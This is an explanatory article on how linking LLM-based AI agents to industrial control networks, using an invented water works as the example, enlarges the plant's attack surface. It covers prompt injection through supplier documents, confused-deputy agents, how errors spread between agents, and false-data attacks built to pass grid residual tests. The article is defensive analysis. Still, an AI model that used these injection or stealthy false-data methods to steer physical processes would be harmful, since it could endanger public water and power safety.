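# How connecting AI agents enlarges the attack surface of industrial plants

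## Plant networks and the AI agents connected to them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. Waterworks, power stations, refineries and assembly lines all run on it. OT developed separately from office computing, with its own cables and protocols, and much of the equipment in service still reflects that. Plant owners are now beginning to connect AI agents to OT. These agents are programs built around a language model. They read plant data, consult documents, exchange messages with one another and, in some designs, change how the plant runs.

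Each connection adds to the plant's attack surface, the set of places where somebody could put data into the system, take data out or issue a command. An agent that reads last month's pump records adds a very different kind of exposure from one that can raise a chemical dose. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of a plant's parts, which of them can already communicate, and how little proof of identity many of them require.

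### The control loop

The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (September 2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as the chlorine in treated water, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set-point, then calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor), which changes the process. The sensor then measures the changed process and the cycle repeats, every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

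In a factory or a small utility the controller is usually a programmable logic controller, or PLC: an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and commands its actuators. A very common program is proportional-integral-derivative control, which computes the command u from the error e:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt), where e = set-point − reading

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants when they tune the loop. After that, the only outside inputs are the set-point and the reading. Anyone who can alter either of them can steer the actuator without changing the program, which will still calculate correctly.

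Loops can also set the targets of other loops. In a cascade, a slow outer loop might measure the chlorine level at the outlet and keep adjusting the dosing rate that a fast inner loop maintains. The inner loop cannot check whether the rate it is given is sensible.

Operators supervise the control loops through screens called human-machine interfaces, where they watch the process and change set-points. Where sites are spread over a wide area, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their data in one control centre. In one NIST example, the SCADA server polls the field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new set-points as needed. A database called the historian stores sensor readings and controller values over time. The engineering workstation holds the programming interface to the PLC, so its user can replace the control program,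 whereas an operator can ordinarily change only the program's targets and parameters.

Hazardous processes often also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, which brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from everything else. NIST notes that some modern designs let it communicate with the control system, which is convenient but reduces that separation.

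### Levels, zones and conduits

Plants arrange this equipment in layers. The usual scheme is the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0 at the pipes and motors to 5 at head office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, use the same numbering to show where AI tends to sit. (The two are the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies; seven partner agencies joined them in the guidance, which came out in December 2025.)

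| Level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers | Small pre-trained models inside some PLCs, for example to detect anomalies locally |
| 2 | SCADA, operator screens | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Historian, site-wide systems | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
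| 4–5 | Business networks | AI agents and language models for workflows, joint analysis of plant and office data |

Language models cluster in the bottom row, a long way from the machinery, and often work on data that the plant has exported.

Levels only describe function; traffic is blocked at the borders of zones. Under IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial security, a zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a permitted communication path between two zones. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conduit is typically a firewall or a data diode, a device that lets data through in one direction only. The paper's testbed in Salzburg imitates a plastics factory and has four zones: an enterprise zone, a buffer zone, the shop floor, and a "legacy" zone for devices that cannot meet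 modern security requirements. Each zone has a single conduit with a firewall. The enterprise zone contains the resource-planning software and an "intelligent assistant".

NIST's main rule for the firewalls is that they should permit connections only between neighbouring levels or zones, so a Level 4 machine should never communicate directly with anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. A one-way gateway between Levels 2 and 3 gives stronger protection, because an intruder who takes over the upper levels cannot reach the lower ones through it. NIST acknowledges that plants vary a great deal in how strictly they control traffic leaving the control network, and that a device guarding a zone's border does not stop an intruder already moving around inside.

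Full isolation would be safer still, but most owners do not want it. Sain and colleagues point out that an isolated machine loses the benefits of connectivity, such as precise synchronisation and process optimisation. Owners therefore build conduits, which often lead to old equipment.

### Protocols that do not check the sender

Many industrial protocols include no proof of who sent a message. Modbus, one of the most common, is the clearest example. According to Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006), it has been the industry's de facto standard for serial links since 1979. One device sends a request and another replies. *ICS-SimLab* (2025), a paper on simulating industrial control systems, lists the fields of a serial message: one byte for the device's address, one byte for a function code, and then the data. An old internet draft by Dube lists the function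 codes, including one for reading a controller's registers (its numbered memory cells) and others for writing to them. These registers commonly hold set-points.

None of those fields identifies the requester, so an ordinary Modbus device will write a value to a register whenever it receives a well-formed request to do so. Serial messages also end with a checksum, but it guards against noise on the line, and anyone who can compose a message can compute the checksum. *ICSLure* (2025), which describes a set of decoy controllers for observing attackers, concludes that any party that can reach the device can forge packets and command the PLC.

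This was a reasonable design when the only devices on the cable belonged to the plant and the cable ran behind a locked door. Then Ethernet and internet networking became cheap. Modbus TCP puts the same message inside an internet packet, so it can travel as far as the network does, in some cases across the open internet. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) reports a scan in which Modbus TCP was the most common OT service exposed there.

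The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describe a secure version of Modbus that wraps each message in TLS, the encryption layer that web browsers use, and has both sides prove their identity with certificates. Few plants use it. Sain and colleagues date it to 2018 and observe that production machines commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers, so a large share of today's equipment will predate it.

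Age explains only part of the gap, because secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for more than two decades, according to CISA as quoted by MeriTalk. CISA interviewed plant operators in five sectors, including water, to find out why so few had adopted them, and published the answers in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the findings. Upgrading a component to secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Some protection messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that cryptographic signing would make them late. They also worried that an expired certificate could cause a critical safety message to be dropped, which in a plant is worse than most of what the certificate prevents. Many believed that securing a link meant encrypting everything on it,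 but signing alone would expose a forged command and leave the traffic readable for troubleshooting.

Connecting AI agents to plant networks adds to an existing risk, because attackers can already exploit these networks without them. In a 30 July alert, CISA (2026) reported a significant increase in attacks on PLCs at water and wastewater utilities, including cases where intruders changed passwords to lock operators out.

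### What counts as an AI agent

The term "AI" is used broadly in this industry. CISA and ASD's ACSC apply it even to ladder logic, the rung-by-rung notation engineers have used to program PLCs for decades. Ladder logic is fixed automation, in which the controller executes the same engineer-written rules on every cycle. A survey that reports "AI in use" at a plant may therefore have found only ladder logic.

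A classical machine-learning model learns its rule from data. A model that forecasts pump failures takes in a fixed list of vibration and temperature readings and returns a probability. A learned controller also takes in a fixed list of readings, but returns a valve position. Both can produce wrong outputs, including when they are given false numbers, but neither can process text or select its next action.

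An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and memory to choose and carry out steps toward a goal. The tools are functions the model can call, such as a search of the historian. An agent asked why a pump keeps tripping may query the historian, open the pump's manual, query the historian again with a narrower question and draft a work order, without anyone having written that sequence in advance. The two agencies define agents more broadly, as software that uses AI or machine-learning models to process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. That definition would include a learned controller with no language model. The narrower definition is more useful for security because the new exposure comes from the language model, which takes in free text from whatever source supplies it, and that text can contain instructions as well as facts.

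An AI agent is also harder to test than conventional control software. The agencies note that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input does not always produce the same response. An unmodified PLC program that passed its acceptance test last year will behave the same way under the same conditions today. Because an agent may not, a passed test is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in the plant.

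A language model that needs seconds to answer cannot replace a controller that cycles in milliseconds, and the agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. An agent with power over the process would more naturally take the place of the operator or of the outer loop in a cascade, changing a set-point that the PLC then works to maintain. Permission to change a value or program that affects the physical process is called write authority. How dangerous an agent is depends mostly on who has write authority and who can influence whoever has it.

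### What agents do in plants today

*Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) places most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor conditions, flag anomalies and leave the decision to a person. In its typical case, an agent detects that a machine's failures follow the number of cycles it has run rather than the time elapsed, and recommends changing the maintenance schedule. An operator then reviews the evidence and decides. In the next phase, engineers would test agents' recommendations on simulated copies of the plant. Krans and Idzikowski consider agents that rewrite control logic in real time without human approval a longer-term prospect, and they expect human oversight to persist in hazardous settings even then.

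The article is an opinion piece by two engineers at ACS, a firm that builds control systems and industrial facilities, and it names no plants and gives no counts. Such a firm has more reason to exaggerate progress than to play it down, which makes the claim that write authority is still rare easier to believe. But the engineers also report that engineers and operators on the plant floor are trying out AI tools on their own initiative, often with no rules about how those tools may interact with critical systems. A tool running under an operator's own login could have write authority that isn't recorded in any inventory. Write authority is probably still rare among the agents that managers have approved, but there is little basis for assuming the same of the rest.

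CISA and ASD's ACSC favour the same division of labour. They tell owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The predictive-maintenance system in their monitoring example has read-only access to plant data. This is what the agencies want, and plants may do otherwise.

Vendors' announcements need more caution. The agencies report that suppliers are building AI directly into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work, and the agencies expect devices with AI functions for "engineering and modifying control". An announcement of such a product shows that the feature is for sale, but only a plant's owner or an outside investigator can establish whether the plant has switched it on and with what permissions. Research testbeds fall in between. Sain and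 colleagues document the network around their assistant down to the individual firewall, but the moulding machines and robot arms in their factory are simulated.

Read-only agents fit the zone architecture fairly well. The agencies recommend that the OT network push data out to AI systems without giving them standing access inward, and a data diode can enforce that. An agent with write authority cannot work behind an outward-facing diode, because a new set-point has to travel inward, so someone has to open a conduit for it. Even an agent that only advises creates some pressure to loosen the boundaries between zones. Krans and Idzikowski argue that agentic software needs continuous access to data from the whole operation, which is nearly the opposite of what zones are for.

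### An example plant

A small, invented water works has a single treatment line. One sensor measures the water's flow and another its chlorine. One controller reads both and drives a dosing pump to hold the chlorine at its set-point. A historian records the readings and the controller's values. The controller uses plain Modbus, which is a realistic assumption because *Internet-Exposed Modbus*, a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information, describes utilities as relying on the protocol for pumps, valves and treatment.

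The works has four agents. The monitoring agent reads the historian and reports anything unusual. The maintenance agent reads documents from suppliers, such as pump manuals and service bulletins, and proposes repairs. The planning agent reads a feed of expected water demand. The control agent can change set-points through a gateway, software that turns an agent's tool call into a request in an industrial protocol.

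| Component | Zone | Takes in | Passes on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor, chlorine sensor | Control (Levels 0–2) | Physical measurements | Controller |
| Controller | Control | Readings, set-points | Dosing pump, historian |
| Gateway | Control, at the border | Requests from the control agent | Controller |
| Historian | Operations (Level 3) | Readings, controller values | Monitoring agent |
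| Monitoring agent | Operations | Historian records | Operator; control agent if connected |
| Control agent | Operations | Operator's goals; other agents' output if connected | Gateway |
| Maintenance agent | Business (Level 4) | Supplier documents | Operator; control agent if connected |
| Planning agent | Business | Demand feed | Operator; control agent if connected |

The table omits the operator's screen and the engineering workstation, which are the same with or without agents. Of the four agents, only the control agent has write authority, and in the basic layout no operator approves its changes first. This arrangement already goes beyond both common practice and the agencies' advice.

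The owner can run the four agents separately, with a person carrying findings between them, or connect them through agent channels. An agent channel is any path by which one agent's output becomes another agent's input, including shared memory and files. In the simplest connected version, the monitoring, maintenance and planning agents each have one channel, which leads to the control agent.

Every link in this layout stays inside a zone or joins two neighbouring ones, so firewalls that follow NIST's rule would allow all of them. The maintenance agent, which sits in the business zone with its supplier documents, has no direct connection to the controller, but it is connected to the control agent, which is connected to the gateway.

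## What an attack surface is and how connections enlarge it

Most security writers would say that this chain, from supplier documents to the gateway, enlarges the plant's attack surface, but they use the phrase loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that used the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions it found fell under six themes. A plant owner who hears that AI agents enlarge the attack surface could take this to mean more ways for an attacker to get in, more software flaws, or more danger, and one can increase without the others.

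### Entry points, channels and untrusted data

The idea of an attack surface began as a way to compare versions of Windows. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing counted a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs or reported vulnerabilities. They listed twenty features that attackers often used, such as open sockets and enabled guest accounts, and weighted each one by expert judgement. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest measured surface of the seven versions they compared, which fitted its record against worms. But when Wing and Pratyusa Manadhata tried the method on Linux, they found no systematic way to choose the weights.

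*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the list of features with a definition. An attacker has to send data into a system or get data out of it, so the attack surface is whatever makes that possible. Entry and exit points are the functions in the system's code through which data enters or leaves. Channels are the connections an outsider uses to reach those functions, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are stored data that both the outsider and the system can access, such as files and database records, so an attacker can leave something there for the system to read later.

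In the example water works, the function the maintenance agent uses to open a service bulletin is an entry point. The network connection to the supplier's document portal is a channel, and the bulletin saved on disk is an untrusted data item.

A function that receives data from outside is a direct entry point. Any function that the data is then passed to is an indirect entry point and also belongs to the attack surface, no matter how many functions the data has already passed through.

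Some entry points are much more useful to an attacker than others. Manadhata and Wing weigh each resource by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of gaining access to it. For a function, they estimate damage from the privileges it runs with and effort from the access rights a caller needs. A system's measurement is then a set of three totals:

(Σ damage/effort over entry and exit points, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over untrusted data items)

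The numbers in these ratios are a matter of judgement, as Manadhata and Wing acknowledge, but their basic theorem does not depend on them. If system A has every resource that a similar system B has and at least one more, then every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has additional ones. This is because A can perform every sequence of actions that B can, plus at least one that uses the extra resource. However, a "potential attack" here means any sequence in which data crosses the system's boundary, and most such sequences would do no harm.

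### Vulnerability, threat, risk and reach

Suppose a former employee of a pump supplier still has a login to the supplier's document portal. The portal connection is part of the water works' attack surface even if he never uses it. He is a threat, meaning somebody with the means and perhaps the motive to attack. If the maintenance agent follows instructions it finds in a bulletin, that is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The risk is the probability that he tries and succeeds, multiplied by the harm that would result. His reach is the set of components he can influence from the portal, which might include only one agent's draft work orders or extend to the dosing pump.

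Manadhata and Wing stress that a system with a large attack surface can have few vulnerabilities. Their model leaves out the attacker's skill and resources. Attack surface is more closely related to risk, which the standard formula calculates by adding up probability times consequence over everything that could go wrong. Manadhata and Wing replace consequence with the damage-effort ratio and set every probability to 1, because nobody can predict which functions will turn out to have flaws. Their measurement is therefore an estimate of risk that assumes an attacker can exploit everything exposed.

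They also describe one system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another with a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first has the larger measurement, at 1,000 against 999, although most people would consider it more secure. Manadhata and Wing set this case aside because they compare only similar systems, such as two mail servers, whose entry points have comparable ratios. They tested the metric on such software. The developers of ProFTPD, a file server, set out to make it more secure than the older Wu-FTPD, and it scored better on entry and exit points. Most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs also lowered the score.

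A plant with agents does not meet that condition. An entry point might let an outsider influence the reading of a pump manual or the raising of a chlorine dose, and the second is worse by orders of magnitude. A single total for the whole plant would mostly reflect the number of minor entry points. The definition of the surface, particularly its recursive part, carries over to plants quite well, but the score is much less useful there.

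### Why the surface might grow faster than the number of agents

Agents widen the attack surface because they rely on tools, outside data sources and memory, each of which gives an attacker something more to exploit. This explanation comes from guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A web search, for example, can bring text containing instructions into the model's input. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes how attackers can plant instructions in outside data and poisoned records in memory, and how suppliers can tamper with the third-party tools they provide.

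A group of agents usually has more inputs than a single agent, because its members tend to read different things. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) uses a six-agent test system in which one agent takes in documents, another takes in replies from outside software and a third takes in database records. The agents at the water works divide their inputs in the same way.

Ten isolated agents with one input each have ten inputs, and each input can mislead only one agent. If the agents are linked, one input can mislead several, because, as *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) notes, one agent's output becomes the input for another. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the receiving agent becomes an indirect entry point for whatever the sender has read. According to the Australian guidance, if agent A fully trusts agent B, a compromise of B can affect A.

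The argument also depends on what each agent is permitted to do. In a hypothetical case from the guidance, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The guidance concerns office systems, but the control agent in the water works also fits this description. A pump supplier has no permission to write to the controller, but the control agent does, and a controller that uses plain Modbus does not check on whose behalf the agent is writing.

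Authority can build up in other ways too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Each is harmless alone, but an agent that has both can leak documents. An agent may also check a permission at the start of a task and act on it several steps later, when the permission should no longer hold.

An outsider's reach can therefore grow faster than the number of agents. If n agents each read a different outside source and work separately, each source can influence one agent, which makes n pairs of source and agent. If every agent can pass on what it has read to every other, each source can influence all n agents, which makes n² pairs. Doubling the number of agents then quadruples the number of pairs.

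*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that the attack surface grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum. This probably refers to combinations of inputs and actions, whose number is a product where every input can affect every action. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source agent, proposes a score that multiplies four factors for each exposed interface, including how far the interface amplifies an attacker's privileges, and adds up the results. It also defines faster-than-linear growth through a "curvature" term, which is positive when a gain in capability brings a disproportionate gain in exposure. Whether a given plant's attack surface grows this way depends on how the owner connects the agents.

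### Counting paths in the water works

The works has three outside sources. Supplier documents go to the maintenance agent, the demand feed goes to the planning agent, and field sensor readings go to the monitoring agent through the historian. The sensors count as an outside source because somebody on site could tamper with them. The operator's goals for the control agent are not included because they come from inside.

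A path here is a route from one of these sources to the controller that passes through the agents without visiting any of them twice. Every path must end with the control agent and the gateway, because no other agent has write authority.

If the agents only advise people, there is no automatic path through them to the controller. A misled agent may mislead the operator, but a person still has to make the change. (The sensors also feed the controller directly, as they would in a plant with no agents. The counts here cover only the routes that the agents add.)

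If the monitoring, maintenance and planning agents each report to the control agent, there are 3 paths, one for each source.

If all four agents are allowed to message each other, a hostile supplier document can influence the control agent by more paths. The document first influences the maintenance agent, which can then influence the control agent directly, through the planning agent, through the monitoring agent, or through both in either order. That makes 5 paths from this source and, by symmetry, 5 from each of the other two, for a total of 15.

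The general formula follows from the same reasoning. With n agents, one receives the source and one is the control agent, which leaves n − 2 that a path might use along the way. A path that uses k of them can choose the first in n − 2 ways, the second in n − 3 ways and so on, which gives (n − 2)!/(n − 2 − k)! possible orders. Adding these up for every possible k gives the number of paths from one source:

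P(n) = Σ (n − 2)!/(n − 2 − k)!, for k from 0 to n − 2

For four agents this is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. For six it is 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65, and for ten it is 109,601. For three or more agents, multiplying (n − 2)! by e, about 2.718, and rounding down gives the same result.

| Agents | Layout | Channels between agents | Paths from one source | Channels to cut to stop one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All report to control agent | 3 | 1 | 1 |
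| 4 | All message each other | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | All report to control agent | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | All message each other | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| 10 | All report to control agent | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | All message each other | 90 | 109,601 | 9 |

Whether any path to the controller exists matters more than how many there are, even when the count reaches 109,601, because an attacker needs only one that works. The 3-path and 15-path versions of the water works let the same three sources reach the same controller. The most important change for the chlorine dose comes when the owner first connects the advisory agents to the control agent, which raises the number of paths from 0 to 3. Before that, nobody could affect the controller through a pump manual without also persuading a person.

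One effect of the additional channels is that each source can influence more agents. Through messages alone, a source can influence one agent when the agents are separate, two when they all report to the control agent, and four when they all message each other, for totals of 3, 6 and 12 source-agent pairs. In the last arrangement, a supplier document could influence the monitoring agent, which is supposed to detect problems with the chlorine.

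Connections also make a source harder to shut out. When every agent reports only to the control agent, removing one channel keeps the supplier documents from reaching it. When all four agents message each other, the owner has to remove three channels. By Menger's theorem, a standard result about networks, the smallest number of links that must be removed equals the largest number of routes that share no link. In the fully connected layout, that number is n − 1 for n agents. It grows linearly with the number of agents, while the number of paths grows much faster, because most paths are rearrangements of the same few links.

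The extra paths also raise an attacker's chances, though not in proportion to their number. Suppose the maintenance agent has accepted a false claim, and each channel has a 30% chance of carrying it to the next agent, independently of the others. With one direct channel, the claim reaches the control agent 30% of the time. With all four agents connected to one another, it does so about 44% of the time. If the chance on each channel is 10%, the extra paths raise the total only from 10% to about 12%. Long paths add very little because every channel along them has to carry the claim.

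These percentages are invented, and the channels are probably not independent. In the small trials of *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a hostile prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work well on others, so in a plant that uses one model throughout, attacks through different channels may mostly succeed or fail together. The same trials show that a path on a diagram may not carry an attack. In one group chat, an agent gave away the secret it was supposed to keep, but the two other agents did not repeat it. However, in a system where one agent directed several others, a prompt failed in all five trials when sent once and succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times.

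### Objections to the growth argument

The argument that paths grow faster than the number of agents assumes that every agent can influence every other, but an owner doesn't have to build a plant that way. If all agents report only to the control agent, each new agent adds one channel and one path, so ten agents have nine paths between them and the claim is false. Each new reading agent does still give one more outside source a way to reach the controller, which may be a serious enough risk for a water works.

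Zones can also remove channels. The maintenance and planning agents sit in the business zone, and the monitoring and control agents sit in the operations zone. If the owner allowed messages to travel only from the operations zone to the business zone, 14 of the 15 paths would disappear, leaving only the route from the sensors through the monitoring agent. The Australian guidance describes the opposite case, in which poor segmentation lets an attacker move from one group of agents to the next. NIST's rule about neighbouring zones does not help here, since it permits all 12 channels. The one-way restriction would also keep repair proposals and demand forecasts from reaching the control agent, which was presumably why the owner connected the agents.

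A stronger objection is that an agent may replace a more dangerous connection. Suppose the pump supplier's technicians currently log in to the engineering workstation from home and could replace the controller's whole program from there. The owner closes that login and relies instead on a maintenance agent that reads the supplier's documents and can, at worst, influence a set-point. The new surface does not contain the old one, so Manadhata and Wing's theorem does not apply, and the comparison depends on how much damage each connection allows and how hard each is to reach. The plant may well be safer with the agent. But if the owner keeps the login open as a backup, the new surface contains the old one and the theorem applies.

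The comparison should also include options without agents. The Australian guidance advises organisations to consider eliminating a low-value process, which may carry less risk than automating it with an agent.

Finally, a larger attack surface might come with a lower probability of harm. Each added agent is another input, but it may also notice that a claim is false and send a correction through the same channels that can carry falsehoods. Counting inputs and channels doesn't show which effect is larger, so testing this objection requires experiments.

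### Experiments with more and fewer links

Several research groups have varied the links among agents and measured the effect, with mixed results. None of the experiments described below connected the agents to an industrial controller.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran the most direct test. Six agents, all using the older model GPT-3.5, answered exam questions together. The researchers started with every agent connected and removed links at random until only a chain was left. At each stage they made one agent give a wrong answer and recorded how often this turned a correct group answer into a wrong one, over 500 questions. Errors spread most in the fully connected group, and the measured effect was up to 19% smaller in the chain. The measure gives less weight to agents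 with many connections, so the unweighted difference was probably larger. Correct answers also spread better with more links. When the researchers gave one agent the right answer, the effect was 10.5% higher in the fully connected group than in the chain. The groups did best overall with a moderate number of links.

Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, found nearly the reverse. Their agents handled refunds and warranty claims, with separate roles for customer records, company policy and so on. The researchers rewrote the messages on one channel at a time to include plausible falsehoods, and counted how often a correct decision became a wrong one. On average, this happened about 35% of the time in a chain of five agents and about 10% of the time when all five messaged each other.

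The two results can be reconciled because the studies tested different attacks. Shen and colleagues corrupted an agent, which in a fully connected group misleads all the others at once. Li and colleagues corrupted a channel, so only one recipient got the false message and the others could contradict it. Their figures are also averages per channel, and the chain has 4 channels while the fully connected network has 20. On a typical task, an attacker could have changed the outcome through roughly 1.4 of the chain's 4 channels, compared with 2 of the full network's 20. An attacker limited to a random channel would therefore be more likely to succeed in the chain, while one who could choose the channel would have slightly more options in the full network.

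The attacker's position in the network matters too. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers at the centre of star-shaped networks, at the points of the stars and in fully connected groups. It found that a single agent could take over a group if it was stubborn and persuasive enough, and that an agent's influence on the others depended largely on the layout of the links. In the paper's model, each agent forms its opinion partly from a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. An agent at the point of a star has only one neighbour, the centre. In a fully connected group of six, each agent has five neighbours, so an attacker's opinion makes up a fifth of the average if agents weigh their neighbours equally. This complicates the case for having every agent report to the control agent, which keeps the number of paths low but makes one agent's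 opinion decisive.

Adding agents has mixed effects too. Abedini and colleagues found that adding honest agents made a group harder to take over. *AgentSafe* (2025) tested a defence of the same name on groups of 4 to 10 agents in four layouts, and the harm score of the undefended groups rose notably as they got larger. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) identifies a confounding factor in any such comparison. Unless the experimenters fix a message budget, changing the links also changes how much the agents communicate. In the study by Shen and colleagues, each agent read the output of all its neighbours, so removing links also gave it less to read.

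The experiment with the corrupted agent is probably the closer match for the water works, because a poisoned bulletin would distort the maintenance agent's information and so everything it sends the others. The protection Li and colleagues observed also depends on what information the other agents have. Average attack success was 35% in customer service, where each agent had only its own records, and 7% in a debate task where every agent had the same question. In the water works, only the maintenance agent reads the supplier's documents, so the other three would have nothing to check its false report against, however many channels they received it through.

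## False sensor readings

Of the three outside sources at the water works, only the sensors also feed the controller directly, so a falsified reading may mislead both the controller and the agents. Security engineers call this attack false data injection. The system works correctly but acts on wrong facts. Controllers faced this attack long before AI agents existed, but agents add a second route to the same harm, because a false number in the historian, which the controller never reads, can now lead to a new set-point.

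### False, repeated and missing data

Suppose the chlorine set-point is 1.0 mg per litre and an attacker makes the sensor read 0.4 too low. The controller raises the dose until the reading returns to 1.0, because its integral term keeps growing while any error remains. The water then contains 1.4 mg per litre. The historian records a steady 1.0, so the monitoring agent finds nothing wrong with the chlorine. The only sign of trouble is that the pump is dosing more than usual.

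Suppose the sensor works, but an intruder subtracts 0.4 from each chlorine value on its way to the historian. The controller gets correct readings and holds the water at 1.0. The monitoring agent reads 0.6 and reports that chlorine is low. If it has a channel to the control agent, that agent may raise the set-point to 1.4, and the controller will then hold the water at 1.4. The historian will show 1.0, the level the operator wanted.

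In the second case, a working controller would have closed the gap between the reading of 0.6 and the set-point of 1.0, so a persistent gap suggests that either the record is wrong or the pump is broken. An agent could work this out, but it could also send the maintenance agent to look for a pump fault.

*Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction in tests based on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers in Singapore built for security experiments. In "control-path deception", the false value changes what the controller does, and the consequences appear in the historian. In a "split view", the supervisory records look normal while the control-level records contain the abnormal values. An agent that reads only the historian is very unlikely to detect a well-made split view, however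 well it reasons.

In a replay attack, the intruder records genuine readings and sends them again later, often to hide something else. This breaks the control loop because the dose no longer affects the readings. If the recording averages 0.05 below the set-point, the integral term keeps growing and the pump speeds up for as long as the recording runs. An agent is likely to accept replayed readings because they are real, with the right range, noise and daily pattern. To detect the replay, it would have to notice that the readings exactly match those from an earlier day or that they do not change with the dose.

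Data can also stop arriving, for instance when an attacker floods the network with traffic. Depending on its program, the controller may then hold the last value, raise an alarm or bring the process to a safe state. Holding a value slightly below the set-point has the same effect as replaying it. An agent that queries the historian gets an empty result or an old value with an old timestamp, but a language model may still use the last figure it has to answer a question about the present. Attackers can also change when network observations arrive without changing their values. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes such an attack on industrial intrusion detectors.

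An engineer can calculate how far a false reading will move a controller, because the reading enters one formula at one place. In the example, a sensor error of 0.4 produces an error of 0.4 in the water. The effect on an agent is much harder to bound. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that every input to a language model can influence its output to some extent. It also distinguishes injected instructions from false data, which need not contain a command because the agent may choose the harmful action itself while trying to help. A false low chlorine reading might lead it to raise the set-point, order more chlorine or shut down a healthy pump. Unlike a control loop, however, an agent can look for further evidence before it acts.

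### The residual test and what passes it

Electricity grids have more meters than they strictly need, so their operators can check the readings against one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard check, which starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown true quantities, and e is the list of the meters' errors. The matrix H gives the reading each meter should show for any given x. The control centre calculates x̂, the estimate of x that best fits all the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. It raises an alarm if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set τ from the meters' normal errors and the false-alarm rate they will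 accept.

For example, if two flow meters measure the same flow in one pipe, H is a column of two ones. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate of the flow is the average of their readings. With a typical error of 0.2 m³ per hour and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.52.

| Readings (m³ per hour) | Estimate | Unexplained part | Size of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
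| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
| 12 and 10 | 11 | 1 and −1 | 1.41 | Yes |
| 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
| 10.7 and 10 | 10.35 | 0.35 and −0.35 | 0.49 | No |

Changing one reading from 10 to 12 sets off the alarm, but changing both does not. Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in any system of this form. If an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

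(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before. In the third row of the table, a is (2, 2) and c is 2. The last row shows a smaller weakness that they also analysed: an attacker with only one meter can still shift the estimate a little, within the margin that the test allows for ordinary error.

The second meter therefore helps only if the attacker cannot alter both. More generally, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always alter readings without changing the residual. On a single pipe, the attacker must control one more meter for each meter added. Having many meters protects a large grid less than one might expect, because most quantities affect only a few nearby meters. In a simulated grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually put a chosen error into one chosen quantity by altering 10 meters.

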